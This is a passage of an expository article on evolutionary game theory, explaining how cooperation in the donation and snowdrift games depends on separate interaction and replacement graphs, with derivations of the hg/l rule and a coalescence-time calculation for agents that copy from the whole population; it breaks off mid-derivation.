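# Interaction graphs and replacement graphs: cooperation when agents play locally but learn from elsewhere

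## Two jobs that one network usually does

A worker at a large company deals every day with the same four colleagues, and they trade favors and sometimes let each other down. But she picks up most of her habits, including how readily she does a favor, by copying people in other offices whose careers seem to go well. She is therefore part of two networks, one linking her to the people whose conduct affects her and another to the people whose conduct she might adopt.

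Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviors spread through a population in which successful agents leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Much of it concerns cooperation, because an agent that gives something up to help others should lose out to one that only takes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have placed agents on networks and found that this can allow cooperation to survive. Most of these models use a single network, so agents copy the same neighbors they interact with. This assumption is convenient, but the survival of cooperation depends on it to a surprising degree.

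### The donation game

The usual test case is the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector does nothing. One encounter then pays an agent as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Agent defects | b | 0 |

If b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn nothing, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Defecting saves an agent the cost c whatever its partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone), although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, as Hauert and Szabó (2025) explain in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*.

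Each agent on a network plays with all its neighbors and uses the same strategy toward each. A cooperator with k neighbors, i of them cooperators, collects bi − ck, while a defector with j cooperating neighbors collects bj. Agents have no memory of past encounters, no reputations and no way to punish each other, so if cooperation does well, it must be because of the network and the way agents copy each other on it.

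### Fitness, chance and the well-mixed population

The models convert payoff into fitness, a number that fixes how likely an agent is to reproduce, or to serve as a model for somebody else:

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff

The parameter w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the game affects fitness. At w = 1 fitness equals payoff, while at w = 0 the game has no effect and strategies drift at random. Most analytical results assume weak selection, the limit in which payoffs change fitness only slightly. With w = 0.01, an agent that earned 4 has fitness 1.03 and an agent that earned nothing has fitness 0.99.

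The usual defense of assuming weak selection is that any one game is a small part of a life full of games. Another reason, probably the stronger one, is that it makes the problem tractable. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) points out that for selection of arbitrary strength, no efficient general method can work out which strategy wins on a given graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The paper's weak-selection formula stayed highly accurate in simulations with fitness costs of up to 2.5%, roughly the fitness cost of one cooperative behavior in yeast.

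Chance still largely determines the outcome in a finite population. If no new strategies arise, copying eventually leaves everybody with the same one. The fixation probability of cooperation is the probability that a single cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, eventually leads to the whole population cooperating. If the game had no effect on fitness, this probability would be 1/N, since each of the N agents would be equally likely to be the source of the strategy that everyone ends up with. Selection favors cooperation when the fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Another criterion, used in some papers, is whether a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over the population than a lone defector among cooperators. For the donation game on the regular networks discussed below, where all agents have equally many neighbors, the two criteria lead to the same condition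 when the population is large.

In a population of a hundred, selection "favors" cooperation if a lone cooperator's strategy has more than a 1% chance of taking over. Under weak selection, that chance is only slightly above 1% even when cooperation is favored, so the strategy will still usually die out.

The baseline is the well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet and to copy every other. As a graph, it has an edge between every pair of agents. Suppose i of the N agents cooperate in the donation game. A cooperator has i − 1 cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners, and a defector has i. Averaged over partners, a cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). A defector therefore earns c + b/(N − 1) more than a cooperator, however many agents cooperate, so selection in a well-mixed population always opposes cooperation in this game.

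As Allen and colleagues note, a large well-mixed population favors the cooperative strategy in any two-strategy game where cooperators out-earn defectors when half the population cooperates. In the donation game, cooperators earn exactly c less than defectors, but other cooperative interactions meet the condition. A population can therefore cooperate without help from its structure, which is easy to miss in the donation game because cooperation there does need that help.

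### Three ways to update

An update rule turns fitness into change, one agent at a time. Three rules dominate the literature.

- Death-birth updating: pick an agent uniformly at random, and let it give up its place. Its neighbors compete for the vacancy, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. A copy of the winner's strategy fills the place.
- Imitation updating: pick an agent at random in the same way, but enter its own strategy in the competition along with those of its neighbors, again in proportion to fitness. It may therefore stay as it is.
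- Birth-death updating: pick an agent from the whole population with a chance proportional to its fitness, and let it reproduce. Its copy replaces one of its neighbors, picked at random without regard to that neighbor's fitness.

Small fitness differences only slightly change which strategy fills a vacancy. Suppose an agent is replaced under death-birth updating, and its four neighbors are one cooperator with fitness 1.02 and three defectors with fitness 1.00. The cooperator's strategy fills the vacancy with probability 1.02/4.02, or 25.4%, compared with 25% if all four had equal fitness. This small bias adds up over many thousands of steps.

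The names come from biology, but replacement need not involve death. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) interpret the same steps as learning, where a random individual decides to revise its strategy, picks a "teacher" with probability proportional to fitness, and imitates it. Genetic replacement and social learning obey the same equations here, so "replacement" covers both.

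### The rule b/c > k

In a well-mixed population the three rules produce nearly the same dynamics. On a network they come apart completely. In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied regular graphs, meaning graphs on which every agent has the same number of neighbors, k. For weak selection and a population much larger than k, they found that death-birth updating favors cooperation if

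b/c > k

The critical ratio is the value that b/c must exceed. If each agent has four neighbors, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. The critical ratio rises to k + 2 under imitation updating, and no ratio is high enough under birth-death updating.

The simplest case, a large ring on which everyone has two neighbors, shows where the rule comes from. A long run of cooperators meets a long run of defectors. Call the cooperator at the border C1 and the cooperator behind it C2; call the defector at the border D1 and the one behind it D2. Their payoffs are:

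| C2 | C1 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the border moves only when C1 or D1 is replaced. If D1 is vacating its place, its neighbors C1 and D2 compete for it, with payoffs b − 2c and 0. If C1 is, C2 and D1 compete, with payoffs 2b − 2c and b. In both contests the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − 2c, so the run of cooperators tends to grow when b/c is above 2, the number of neighbors each agent has. Under birth-death updating, the border moves when C1 or D1 reproduces and replaces the other. C1's payoff is b − 2c and D1's is b, so the defector's payoff is higher by 2c whatever the value of b.

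D1 earns more than C1 under either rule. The cooperators survive under death-birth updating because C1 competes for vacancies with D2, never with D1. D2 is a defector one place further back, with no cooperator to exploit.

The descendants of one cooperator always form an unbroken run on a ring, but they scatter into pieces on other graphs, so the 2006 paper relied on pair approximation, a method that tracks how often neighboring agents share a strategy and ignores larger patterns. Like strategies still cluster on these graphs, even when copying is nearly random, because an agent that copies a neighbor sits next to the agent it copied. This clustering produces assortment, which is the amount by which the probability that interaction partners use the same strategy exceeds chance. Ohtsuki and colleagues show in their supplement that the probability of having a cooperating neighbor is higher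 for a cooperator than for a defector by 1/(k − 1). If k is 4 and half the population cooperates, the two probabilities are two thirds and one third.

When a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacancy between them, each has k − 1 other neighbors. Since (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbor than the defector. That neighbor provides a benefit of b, while cooperating with all k neighbors costs ck. The cooperator therefore has the higher average payoff if b > ck, the same rule as before. This effect is known as network reciprocity, the advantage cooperators gain when a network makes them meet each other more often than they would by chance.

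Allen and colleagues describe the same thing in terms of distance. Under death-birth updating, an agent competes with agents two steps away, since those are the other neighbors of the vacant place. A cooperator helps agents one step away. To succeed, it must earn more than its competitors two steps away, who benefit less from the cluster around it. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) confirmed for every possible starting arrangement on a regular graph that death-birth updating can favor cooperation, although birth-death updating never does.

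The rule has limits that matter for small groups. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested it on populations of 100 and 500, with a million runs behind each fixation probability, and concluded that b/c > k is necessary but not quite sufficient. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, give the exact condition for a finite regular graph:

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

With k = 4 and a hundred agents, the critical ratio is 4.26 rather than 4. With k = 4 and eight agents, the denominator is zero, and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. Allen and colleagues computed critical ratios for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, in which agents can have unequal numbers of neighbors. They found that 71% could support cooperation at some ratio, and that this ratio always exceeded the average number of neighbors. A star, in which one hub is joined to every other agent, cannot support cooperation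 at any ratio. So b/c > k is a good guide for sparse networks whose agents have equal numbers of neighbors, but not for some other networks.

### One graph for playing, another for copying

Every step of that argument uses the network twice. Agents copy their neighbors, which places agents with the same strategy next to each other, and their payoffs then depend on games with those same neighbors. If agents copied on one network and played on another, cooperators could cluster on the first and gain nothing from it.

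In *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) gave each job its own graph. They remark that people's role models are seldom those they interact with regularly. The two graphs contain the same agents and differ only in their edges. The interaction graph, H, joins agents that play the game with each other, and each agent has h neighbors on it. The replacement graph, G, which some later papers call the learning network, joins agents whose behavior can replace each other's, and each agent has g neighbors on it. The overlap, l, is how many of an agent's neighbors are the same on both graphs. Agents earn payoffs on H, and the update rule then runs on G. Under death-birth updating, an agent's g neighbors on G compete for its place using the fitness they earned on H.

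For example, six agents sit around a table, numbered 1 to 6 in order. Each plays with the agents on its left and right and the agent directly opposite. Each may copy the agent opposite and the two agents seated two places away.

| Agent | Plays with (H) | May copy (G) | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 6 | 1 |
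| 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

Here h = 3, g = 3 and l = 1. Suppose agent 1 is the only cooperator. It gives up some payoff to help agents 2, 4 and 6, but its strategy can spread in one step only to agents 3, 4 and 5. If agent 4 copies it, the two cooperators help each other. If agent 3 or agent 5 copies it, the new cooperator helps three agents, but agent 1 is not one of them. This example only illustrates the counting, because six agents are too few for cooperation. Even with H used for both jobs, the exact condition above has a zero in its denominator. In a large population with the same h, g and l, the critical ratio under death-birth updating is hg/l, which is 9 here, compared with 3 if the two graphs were the same.

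The overlap can also be zero. Hauert and Szabó arranged agents on a square grid where each plays with its four nearest neighbors and competes with the four diagonal ones. If the grid is colored like a chessboard, an agent on a black square plays only with agents on white squares and copies only agents on black ones. The worker with four colleagues is in the same position if everyone she copies sits in another office, with h = 4 and l = 0.

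Researchers still use this separation. Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, took contact records from an office building, a high school and a village. They built the interaction network from all recorded contacts and the learning network from only the contacts within a short time window. Cooperation became easier than with a single fixed network, which they attribute to some agents having many more role models than others. The 2007 model gives every agent the same h, g and l, so it does not cover this case, and not every mismatch between the graphs should be treated as a loss.

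What happens to cooperation when agents learn from agents other than their partners? For example, a company might run thousands of AI agents that each deal with a few local partners, but pool their experience and use it to shape how all of them behave. The interaction graph would stay sparse, while the replacement graph would seem to connect every agent to every other. If so, the network the agents play on may help cooperation no more than a well-mixed population would. That depends on what exactly the agents share, and on whether anything in their learning resembles one agent's strategy replacing another's.

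## The overlap rule and its derivation

When agents copy others they don't play with, how much the network helps cooperation depends on the overlap between the interaction and replacement graphs. A 2007 letter by Ohtsuki and colleagues introduced the model and gave this relationship for death-birth updating. *Evolutionary graph theory* (Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) gave the full derivation, covered the other two update rules, and extended the model to games with any number of strategies.

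Under death-birth updating, selection favors cooperation if

b/c > hg/l

When the two graphs are the same, h, g and l all equal k, and the condition is b/c > k again. The overlap l can't exceed h or g, so the critical ratio is never lower than the larger of h and g. An agent that copies all four partners and 96 other agents has h = 4, g = 100 and l = 4, which gives a critical ratio of 100.

Ohtsuki and colleagues' conclusion that any mismatch between the graphs makes cooperation harder needs a small qualification. If agents have four partners but copy only three of them, the critical ratio is 4 × 3/3 = 4, the same as if they copied all four. Adding role models who are not partners does raise the ratio.

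### Three kinds of edge

Each agent has l neighbors on both G and H, which it plays with and may copy. It also has g − l neighbors on G only, which it may copy but never plays with, and h − l on H only, which it plays with but never copies.

A cooperator does well if its partners tend to cooperate too, so the derivation starts with the chance that two neighbors use the same strategy. An exact calculation is impractical for large populations because N agents with two strategies have 2^N possible arrangements. The 2007 papers instead use pair approximation, as earlier work on a single graph did, but the calculation must track pairs separately for each kind of edge.

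Under weak selection, clusters form quickly while the overall proportion of cooperators, x, changes slowly. One can therefore calculate the clustering as though the game had no effect and x stayed fixed.

Let r be the probability that two neighbors on G share a recent ancestor, meaning that both got their strategy, directly or through others, from the same agent not long ago. Take two such neighbors, A and B, and suppose A was the last to update. A copied one of its g neighbors on G. With probability 1/g that neighbor was B, and the two now match. Otherwise A copied some other neighbor, E, which is two steps away from B. A then shares an ancestor with B only if E does, and pair approximation puts the probability of this at r × r, one factor for each step. So

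r = 1/g + ((g − 1)/g) × r²

This equation has two solutions: r = 1, which describes a population where everybody already has the same strategy, and r = 1/(g − 1), which applies while both strategies are present. If two neighbors share no recent ancestor, their strategies are effectively independent random draws from the population. With g = 8 and half the population cooperating, a cooperator's neighbor on G cooperates with probability 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/2, or 57%, and a defector's neighbor cooperates with probability 43%.

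Now suppose A and B play together but cannot copy each other. A got its current strategy from some neighbor on G, again called E, so A and B can share an ancestor only if E and B do. E reaches B through one edge of G and one edge that is only on H. If s is the probability that a pair joined only on H shares an ancestor, then s = r × s, and since r is below 1, s must be zero. A partner that an agent never copies is therefore no more likely than anyone else to use the same strategy as the agent.

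Pairs with an edge on both graphs have the same r = 1/(g − 1) as pairs with an edge only on G, because assortment comes entirely from copying, not from playing together.

### Competing for a vacancy

Suppose an agent dies under death-birth updating, and the neighbors on G that compete to replace it include a cooperator and a defector. Cooperating reduces the cooperator's payoff by c for each of its h partners, or ch in total. To have a higher payoff than the defector, the cooperator must have enough additional cooperating partners to outweigh this loss.

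Partners that a competitor only plays with make no difference, since a cooperator's are no more likely to cooperate than a defector's. This leaves the l neighbors that each competitor has on both graphs. The agent giving up its place is one of them with probability l/g, but this is equally likely for both competitors, so on average it favors neither. Apart from that agent, each competitor has on average l − l/g neighbors on both graphs, which equals l(g − 1)/g. Each of these is more likely to cooperate, by 1/(g − 1), if the competitor is the cooperator. The cooperator therefore has on average

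l(g − 1)/g × 1/(g − 1) = l/g

more cooperating partners than the defector. Its average payoff is higher if b × l/g > ch, which is the same as b/c > hg/l.

When the graphs are identical, l/g is 1, and the cooperator has the one additional cooperating neighbor that led to b/c > k. When each agent has six partners and six role models, but only two agents are both, the cooperator has on average a third of an additional cooperating partner and still gives up c for each of its six partners. When the overlap is zero, the cooperator has no additional cooperating partners, so it earns ch less than a defector however large b is.

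Ohtsuki and colleagues derive the same condition by a longer method. They calculate the mean and variance of the change in the proportion of cooperators, then solve a diffusion equation for the fixation probability. Their derivation also shows that b/c > hg/l is the condition under both usual criteria for selection favoring cooperation.

Doubling either h or g while l stays fixed doubles the critical ratio, but for different reasons. With a larger h, a cooperator gives up payoff to help additional agents that are no more likely than average to help it. With a larger g, an agent has more possible sources for its strategy, so it is less likely to share an ancestor with any particular one of them. The formula is symmetric in h and g, so four partners and eight role models with two agents in common give a critical ratio of 16, as do eight partners and four role models with two in common.

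### Imitation and birth-death updating

Under imitation updating, the updating agent's own strategy competes with its neighbors' strategies. When a cooperator and a defector are both neighbors of that agent, the cooperator's average payoff minus the defector's is still bl/g − ch.

When the updating agent is one of the two competitors, they are direct neighbors on G. The cooperator still has l/g more cooperating partners elsewhere. But with probability l/g the two competitors also play each other, and then the defector receives b from the cooperator and gives nothing in return. These two effects cancel, so the cooperator's payoff is lower than the defector's by ch.

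It remains to count how often each comparison arises. The updating agent has g(g − 1)/2 pairs of neighbors, and forms g pairs with the neighbors itself. Direct neighbors differ in strategy less often than agents two steps apart, in the ratio g − 1 to g. Taking this into account, comparisons between two neighbors outweigh comparisons with the updating agent by g to 2. Selection favors cooperation if g(bl/g − ch) − 2ch is positive, or

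b/c > h(g + 2)/l

Ohtsuki and colleagues picture the added 2 as a loop that joins the agent to itself on G. The loop makes G more connected without adding to the overlap. Imitation also breaks the symmetry between h and g, so for a given overlap, few partners and many role models favor cooperation more than the reverse.

Under birth-death updating, an agent reproduces and its copy replaces a direct neighbor on G, so every comparison is between direct neighbors, where local competition cancels the advantage of local help. The cooperator is behind by ch for any h, g and l, so selection never favors cooperation in the donation game. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) also traces the difference between birth-death and death-birth updating to the overlap between an agent's partners and its competitors. It reproduces the difference even in well-mixed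 populations by changing how agents sample the two groups.

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared their rules with older models in which payoffs affect survival instead of reproduction. They concluded that cooperation benefits only when a random step comes before a payoff-dependent one, as in death-birth updating. The order of birth and death seems not to matter in itself.

The critical ratios for several combinations are as follows:

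| h | g | l | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | none | none |

### When the population becomes effectively well-mixed

Ohtsuki and colleagues identify three limits in which a structured population behaves like a large well-mixed one under all three update rules: agents have far more role models than partners (g much larger than h), far more partners than role models (h much larger than g), or almost no overlap between the two (l near zero). In each case l/(hg) becomes very small. Because l can't be larger than h, a large g is enough to make this ratio small even if every partner is also a role model.

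A more general condition shows what "effectively well-mixed" means. Take any game between two strategies, and write R for what a cooperator earns against a cooperator, S for what it earns against a defector, T for what a defector earns against a cooperator, and P for what it earns against a defector. Under death-birth updating, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

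(gh + l)(R − P) > (gh − l)(T − S)

If l is zero, gh cancels and the condition becomes R + S > T + P, which is the rule for a large well-mixed population. The donation game never meets this condition, so selection does not favor cooperation in that game without overlap. Overlap adds weight to R and P, the payoffs agents get when they meet others with the same strategy.

### The simulations

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on random regular graphs. They generated a connected graph G, then built H so that each agent had l edges shared with G and h − l edges found only in H. The populations had 100 or 500 agents, and w was 0.1.

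Each run started with a single cooperator at a random place. For each combination of h, g, l and c/b, the simulation generated 3,000 pairs of graphs and ran the process 5,000 times on each pair, or 15 million runs per combination. Fewer runs would have left too much noise, because the fixation probability differs only slightly from 1/N.

The results matched the theory's main predictions. Under death-birth updating, swapping h and g left the critical ratio unchanged. Under imitation updating, swapping them changed the ratio, while some combinations whose ratios differed under death-birth updating had similar ones, such as (h, g, l) = (8, 4, 2) and (6, 6, 2), which both have a predicted critical ratio of 24.

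But cooperation needed a higher b/c than the rule gives. Measured as c/b, the critical value was lower than predicted by about 0.018 with 100 agents and by about 0.0035 with 500, for all combinations of h, g and l. Subtracting these shifts from l/(hg) and converting back gives roughly the following critical ratios for death-birth updating:

| h, g, l | Rule | 500 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
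| 3, 5, 2 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 6, 8, 4 | 12 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 16 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| 6, 6, 2 | 18 | 19.2 | 26.6 |

Ohtsuki and colleagues write that b/c needs to be "slightly larger" than the rule in a finite population. "Slightly" is fair for 500 agents but somewhat understates the difference for 100. A constant shift in c/b matters most where l/(hg) is small, so the rule puts the required b/c too low for small populations with little overlap.

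Population size seems to account for nearly all of the shift. *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) derives an exact condition for finite populations on graphs that look the same from every agent's position. For the combinations in the simulations, its formula gives shifts of 0.018 to 0.019 with 100 agents and 0.0035 to 0.0038 with 500. These values are close to the simulated shifts, although random regular graphs don't generally have that symmetry. For imitation with 100 agents, the same constant shift fitted less well, and Ohtsuki and colleagues suspect that this update rule needs a different correction.

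For most games the theory also requires N × w to be small, but it was 10 and 50 in these simulations. This requirement does not apply to the donation game, because an agent that switches to defection gains the same amount, c, whatever its partner does.

### The same result as a change in payoffs

In a very large population, chance largely averages out and the proportion of each strategy changes smoothly. The replicator equation describes this for a well-mixed population, where a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to the difference between its average payoff and the average payoff of everybody. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that two graphs add just one term, apart from a change in the overall speed:

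rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ + mᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the proportion of agents using strategy i, fᵢ is the average payoff that strategy would earn in a well-mixed population, and f̄ is the average of fᵢ over all agents. The new term, mᵢ, contains the whole effect of the two graphs. It adjusts only the payoffs between different strategies, and any amount it adds to one strategy's payoff against another is subtracted from the other's, so mᵢ averages to zero over the whole population.

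For the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, death-birth updating, and four neighbors that are the same on both graphs, the adjustment is 1.4. The ordinary payoffs of 4, −1, 5 and 0 become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | 0.4 |
| Agent defects | 3.6 | 0 |

Cooperating is now the better choice against either kind of partner. No agent receives these adjusted payoffs. They include the effects of clustering and competition in a game for a well-mixed population, so that the familiar equation gives the right answer. If the overlap falls from 4 to 1 and everything else stays the same, the adjustment shrinks to 0.24. A cooperator then gets −0.76 against a defector, a defector gets 4.76 against a cooperator, and defecting is better again.

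For the donation game, the equation gives the same critical ratios as the fixation probabilities. Cooperators take over from any starting proportion if the benefit-to-cost ratio is above hg/l, and disappear if it is below. The equation is a good approximation when selection is weak but the population is large enough that N × w is well above 1. In each of the three well-mixed limits, mᵢ vanishes and the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

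### Zero overlap in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing it costs c in labor and is worth b to each of them. If both shovel, each gets b − c/2. If only one does, the shoveler gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both get nothing. Unlike in the donation game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, since shoveling alone is better than staying stuck.

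A large well-mixed population therefore settles into a mixture in which the proportion of cooperators is 1 − c/(2b − c). With b = 3 and c = 2, the proportion is one half.

Ohtsuki and colleagues applied their equation to this game with four partners and four role models per agent. For b = 3, c = 2 and death-birth updating, it gives these proportions of cooperators:

| Overlap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
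|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 50% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 90% |

When the interaction and replacement graphs have zero overlap, network structure doesn't help cooperation, but half the population still cooperates in this game. In the donation game, everyone defects without that help. The level of cooperation without structure therefore depends on the game, and the graphs determine how much structure adds to it.

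In a finite population, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that selection can favor snowdrift cooperators even when l = 0. By their formulas, b/c must then exceed 1.25 for a lone cooperator to be more likely than chance to take over, and 1.5 for it to be more likely to take over than a lone defector. More overlap makes both conditions easier to meet under death-birth updating. The first condition is no longer symmetric in h and g, and having more role models than partners is better for cooperators than the reverse.

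Overlap doesn't always favor cooperation in this game either. Under birth-death updating, it raises the proportion of cooperators only if b/c is above 1.5, and lowers the proportion if b/c is below 1.5.

### What the rule assumes

The formulas require regular graphs, a population much larger than h and g, weak selection, and at least three role models per agent. The graphs also stay fixed while strategies spread.

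Pair approximation is strictly valid only on an infinite tree, a network without closed loops. Random regular graphs have few short loops, so the simulations tested the rule under fairly favorable conditions. Offices and friendship groups have many short loops, because if one person copies two others, those two often copy each other.

It is less clear how well the rule works when agents have unequal numbers of neighbors. Ohtsuki and colleagues point to earlier simulations that used one graph for both interaction and replacement. In these, the formulas for regular graphs also worked well on irregular graphs, including scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many neighbors. Ohtsuki and colleagues are more careful in the letter and mention deviations on scale-free networks. Allen and colleagues later extended their exact weak-selection method to cases where the interaction and replacement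 graphs differ. This method doesn't require regular graphs, but it gives no formula as simple as hg/l.

The derivation's assumption that the population size N is much larger than g matters most for agents that learn from everybody. If every agent can copy every other, g is N − 1, so the formula no longer strictly applies. The limit where g is much larger than h therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the interaction graph stops helping these agents cooperate.

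## Learning from the whole population: the exact result

Under weak selection, copying from the whole population removes the entire advantage that an interaction graph could give cooperators, however few partners each agent has. This result is exact and holds for populations of any size.

### What "effectively well-mixed" means

Let R and S again be what a cooperator earns against a cooperator and against a defector, and let T and P be what a defector earns against each. Allen and Nowak use a theorem by Tarnita and colleagues, which covers a broad class of models under weak selection. A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

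σR + S > T + σP

The structure coefficient σ depends on the graphs, the update rule and the population size, but not on the payoffs. In a well-mixed population of N agents, it equals (N − 2)/N, which is close to 1 when N is large. The higher σ is, the more weight the structure gives to what agents earn against their own kind. For models in which agents can copy anyone, *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Nathanson, Tarnita and Nowak, 2009) interprets σ as how much more likely agents are to play with their own kind than with the other kind.

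A structured population is effectively well-mixed if it has the same σ as a well-mixed population of the same size. Selection then favors cooperation under the same condition in both populations, for any two-strategy game. The populations may still differ in other ways, such as how long a strategy takes to spread.

Cooperation can still succeed under this definition. Suppose two agents can each join a project or work alone. Each gets 5 if both join, but an agent that joins without the other gets nothing. An agent that works alone always gets 2. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and the condition is 5 + 0 > 2 + 2, so a single joiner among solo workers is more likely to take over than a single solo worker among joiners. The donation game never meets the well-mixed condition.

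### Tracing two strategies to a common source

Allen and colleagues calculate the effect of structure by tracing strategies backward in time. If payoffs had no effect, every agent would have copied its strategy from a random neighbor on G, which had copied it from one of its own neighbors, and so on. Tracing two agents' strategies back gives two random walks on G, which meet at the agent from which both strategies came.

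The expected number of steps until they meet is the pair's coalescence time. If one cooperator appears at a random place among defectors, this also equals the expected total time that the two agents have different strategies before one strategy takes over.

A set of linear equations, one for each pair, determines these times. An agent's coalescence time with itself is zero. For two different agents, one of the two walks, chosen at random, takes a step, so the pair's coalescence time is 1 plus the average coalescence time of the pairs that this step can lead to.

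Payoffs come in when a cooperator competes for a vacancy under death-birth updating. Its competitor is two steps away on G, but each of them gets its payoff from partners one step away on H. Write τ(n, m) for the average coalescence time between an agent and whichever agent lies at the end of n random steps on G followed by m random steps on H. In an appendix on different interaction and replacement graphs, Allen and colleagues show that selection favors cooperation in the donation game if

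b × [τ(2,1) − τ(0,1)] > c × τ(2,0)

τ(0,1) is how long a cooperator and its own partner have different strategies, and τ(2,1) is how long the cooperator and its competitor's partner do. If τ(2,1) is larger, the cooperator tends to have more cooperating partners than its competitor has. The right side is what the cooperator loses by giving up c while its competitor defects. Dividing τ(2,0) by the difference in brackets gives the critical ratio.

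Edges on either graph can have weights that determine how often agents play with or copy each other. G must connect the whole population, but H can consist of separate pieces. The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reports that the calculation for about a thousand agents already requires more memory than a personal laptop has. But when agents are equally likely to copy anyone in the population, one can do the calculation by hand.

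### Copying from everyone

The calculation below applies Allen and colleagues' formula to 100 agents, each equally likely to copy any of the other 99. The agents can play on any interaction graph.

At each step back in time, one of the two walks moves to one of 99 other agents, so its chance of landing on the other walk is 1 in 99. Any two different agents therefore have a coalescence time of 99, whether or not they play together. This gives the three quantities in the formula:

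- τ(0,1) is 99, because a partner is always a different agent.
- τ(2,0) is 98, because two steps on G lead back to the starting agent with probability 1/99.
- τ(2,1) is about 98.01, because the agent at the end of two steps on G and one on H is the starting agent with probability 98/99², or about 1%.

The critical ratio is 98/(98.01 − 99), which is −99 before rounding.

A negative critical ratio means that no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation. The ratio is instead the threshold for selection to favor spite, in which an agent bears a cost c to reduce its partner's payoff, so b is negative. If the ratio is −99, the harm must be more than 99 times the cost. Spite can succeed in a finite population because an agent harms its competitors but never itself.

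The critical ratio is the same as in a well-mixed population, where a defector's lead is c + b/(N − 1). With 100 agents, that lead is zero when b = −99c. The calculation above doesn't depend on the shape of the interaction graph, so a ring, a star and fifty isolated pairs all have a critical ratio of −99.

This is because, when agents copy from everyone and selection is weak, every arrangement of a given number of cooperators is equally likely. An agent may have the same single partner forever, but on average that partner is no more likely to cooperate than a randomly chosen agent. The fixation probabilities are therefore the same as in a well-mixed population, to the accuracy of the weak-selection calculation. For symmetric interaction graphs, Allen and Nowak's formulas give the same value, σ = (N − 2)/N, under death-birth, imitation and birth-death updating.

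This reasoning assumes that agents keep their partners when they change strategy. In the models that Nathanson and colleagues study, an agent that copies another's strategy can also take over its group memberships. Structure can then favor cooperation even though agents learn from everyone.

Close partnerships promote cooperation only if agents also copy their partners. When agents play and copy along the same edges, Allen and colleagues find that strong pairwise ties are the best structure for cooperation. Suppose each of 100 agents does half its playing and half its copying with one partner, and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 98 agents. Their formula then gives a critical ratio of about 4.2. If the agents play the same way but copy everyone equally, the ratio is −99.

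### Copying from part of the population

Most learning lies between copying four neighbors and copying everyone. A simple formula covers the cases in between if both graphs look the same from every agent's position, and if a random step on G followed by one on H leads to the same places, with the same probabilities, as the two steps in reverse order. Rings and tori (grids whose opposite edges join up) meet these conditions when every agent finds its partners and role models at the same relative positions.

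Allen and Nowak state the condition for such graphs in terms of the probability that a random walk returns to its start. They don't write it in terms of h, g and l, but a short derivation gives that form.

Lengthening a walk by one step on G changes the average coalescence time between the agents at its two ends by Np − 1, where p is the probability that the original walk ended where it began. If the two ends were different agents, the extra step reduces their coalescence time by one on average. If they were the same agent, the step separates the two lines of descent, which on these graphs take N steps on average to meet again, counting the separating step. The average coalescence time in that case rises from zero to N − 1.

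We start from τ(0,0) = 0, where p is 1, and the first step gives τ(1,0) = N − 1. An agent is never its own role model, so p is now 0, and the next step gives τ(2,0) = N − 2.

The same method gives the difference between τ(2,1) and τ(0,1). An agent is never its own partner, so the first added step on G changes the time by −1. For the next one, p is the probability that a step on G and a step on H lead back to the start. The agent's role model is also its partner with probability l/g, and that partner then picks the agent from its own h partners with probability 1/h. This makes p equal to l/(gh), and the difference is Nl/(gh) − 2. So

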